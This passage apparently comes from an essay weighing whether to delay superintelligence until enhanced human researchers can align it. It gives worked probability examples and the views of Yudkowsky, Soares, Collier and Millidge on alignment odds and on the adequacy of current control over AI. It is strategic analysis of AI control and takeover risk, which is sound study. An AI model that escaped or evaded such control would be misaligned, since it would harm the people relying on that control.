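Suppose r is 5%. If enhanced researchers would raise the chance of a good superintelligence from 50% to 80%, she should prefer enhancement first as long as m is below about 34%. If they would raise it from 10% to 50%, m only has to be below 79%. If AI developers already had a 90% chance of success, m would have to be below about 5%, even if enhanced researchers were certain to succeed.

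Yudkowsky and Soares think a is close to zero, so they can accept a substantial risk from enhanced people. Collier thinks researchers may learn to align AI by studying weaker systems, which would raise a and make waiting less valuable. Millidge also thinks today's control over AI is inadequate, but he expects m to be large because he thinks enhanced humans would be even harder to control. The formula leaves out how pleasant her life would be during the wait, which is another reason to favour enhancement if she would keep her work and her vote.
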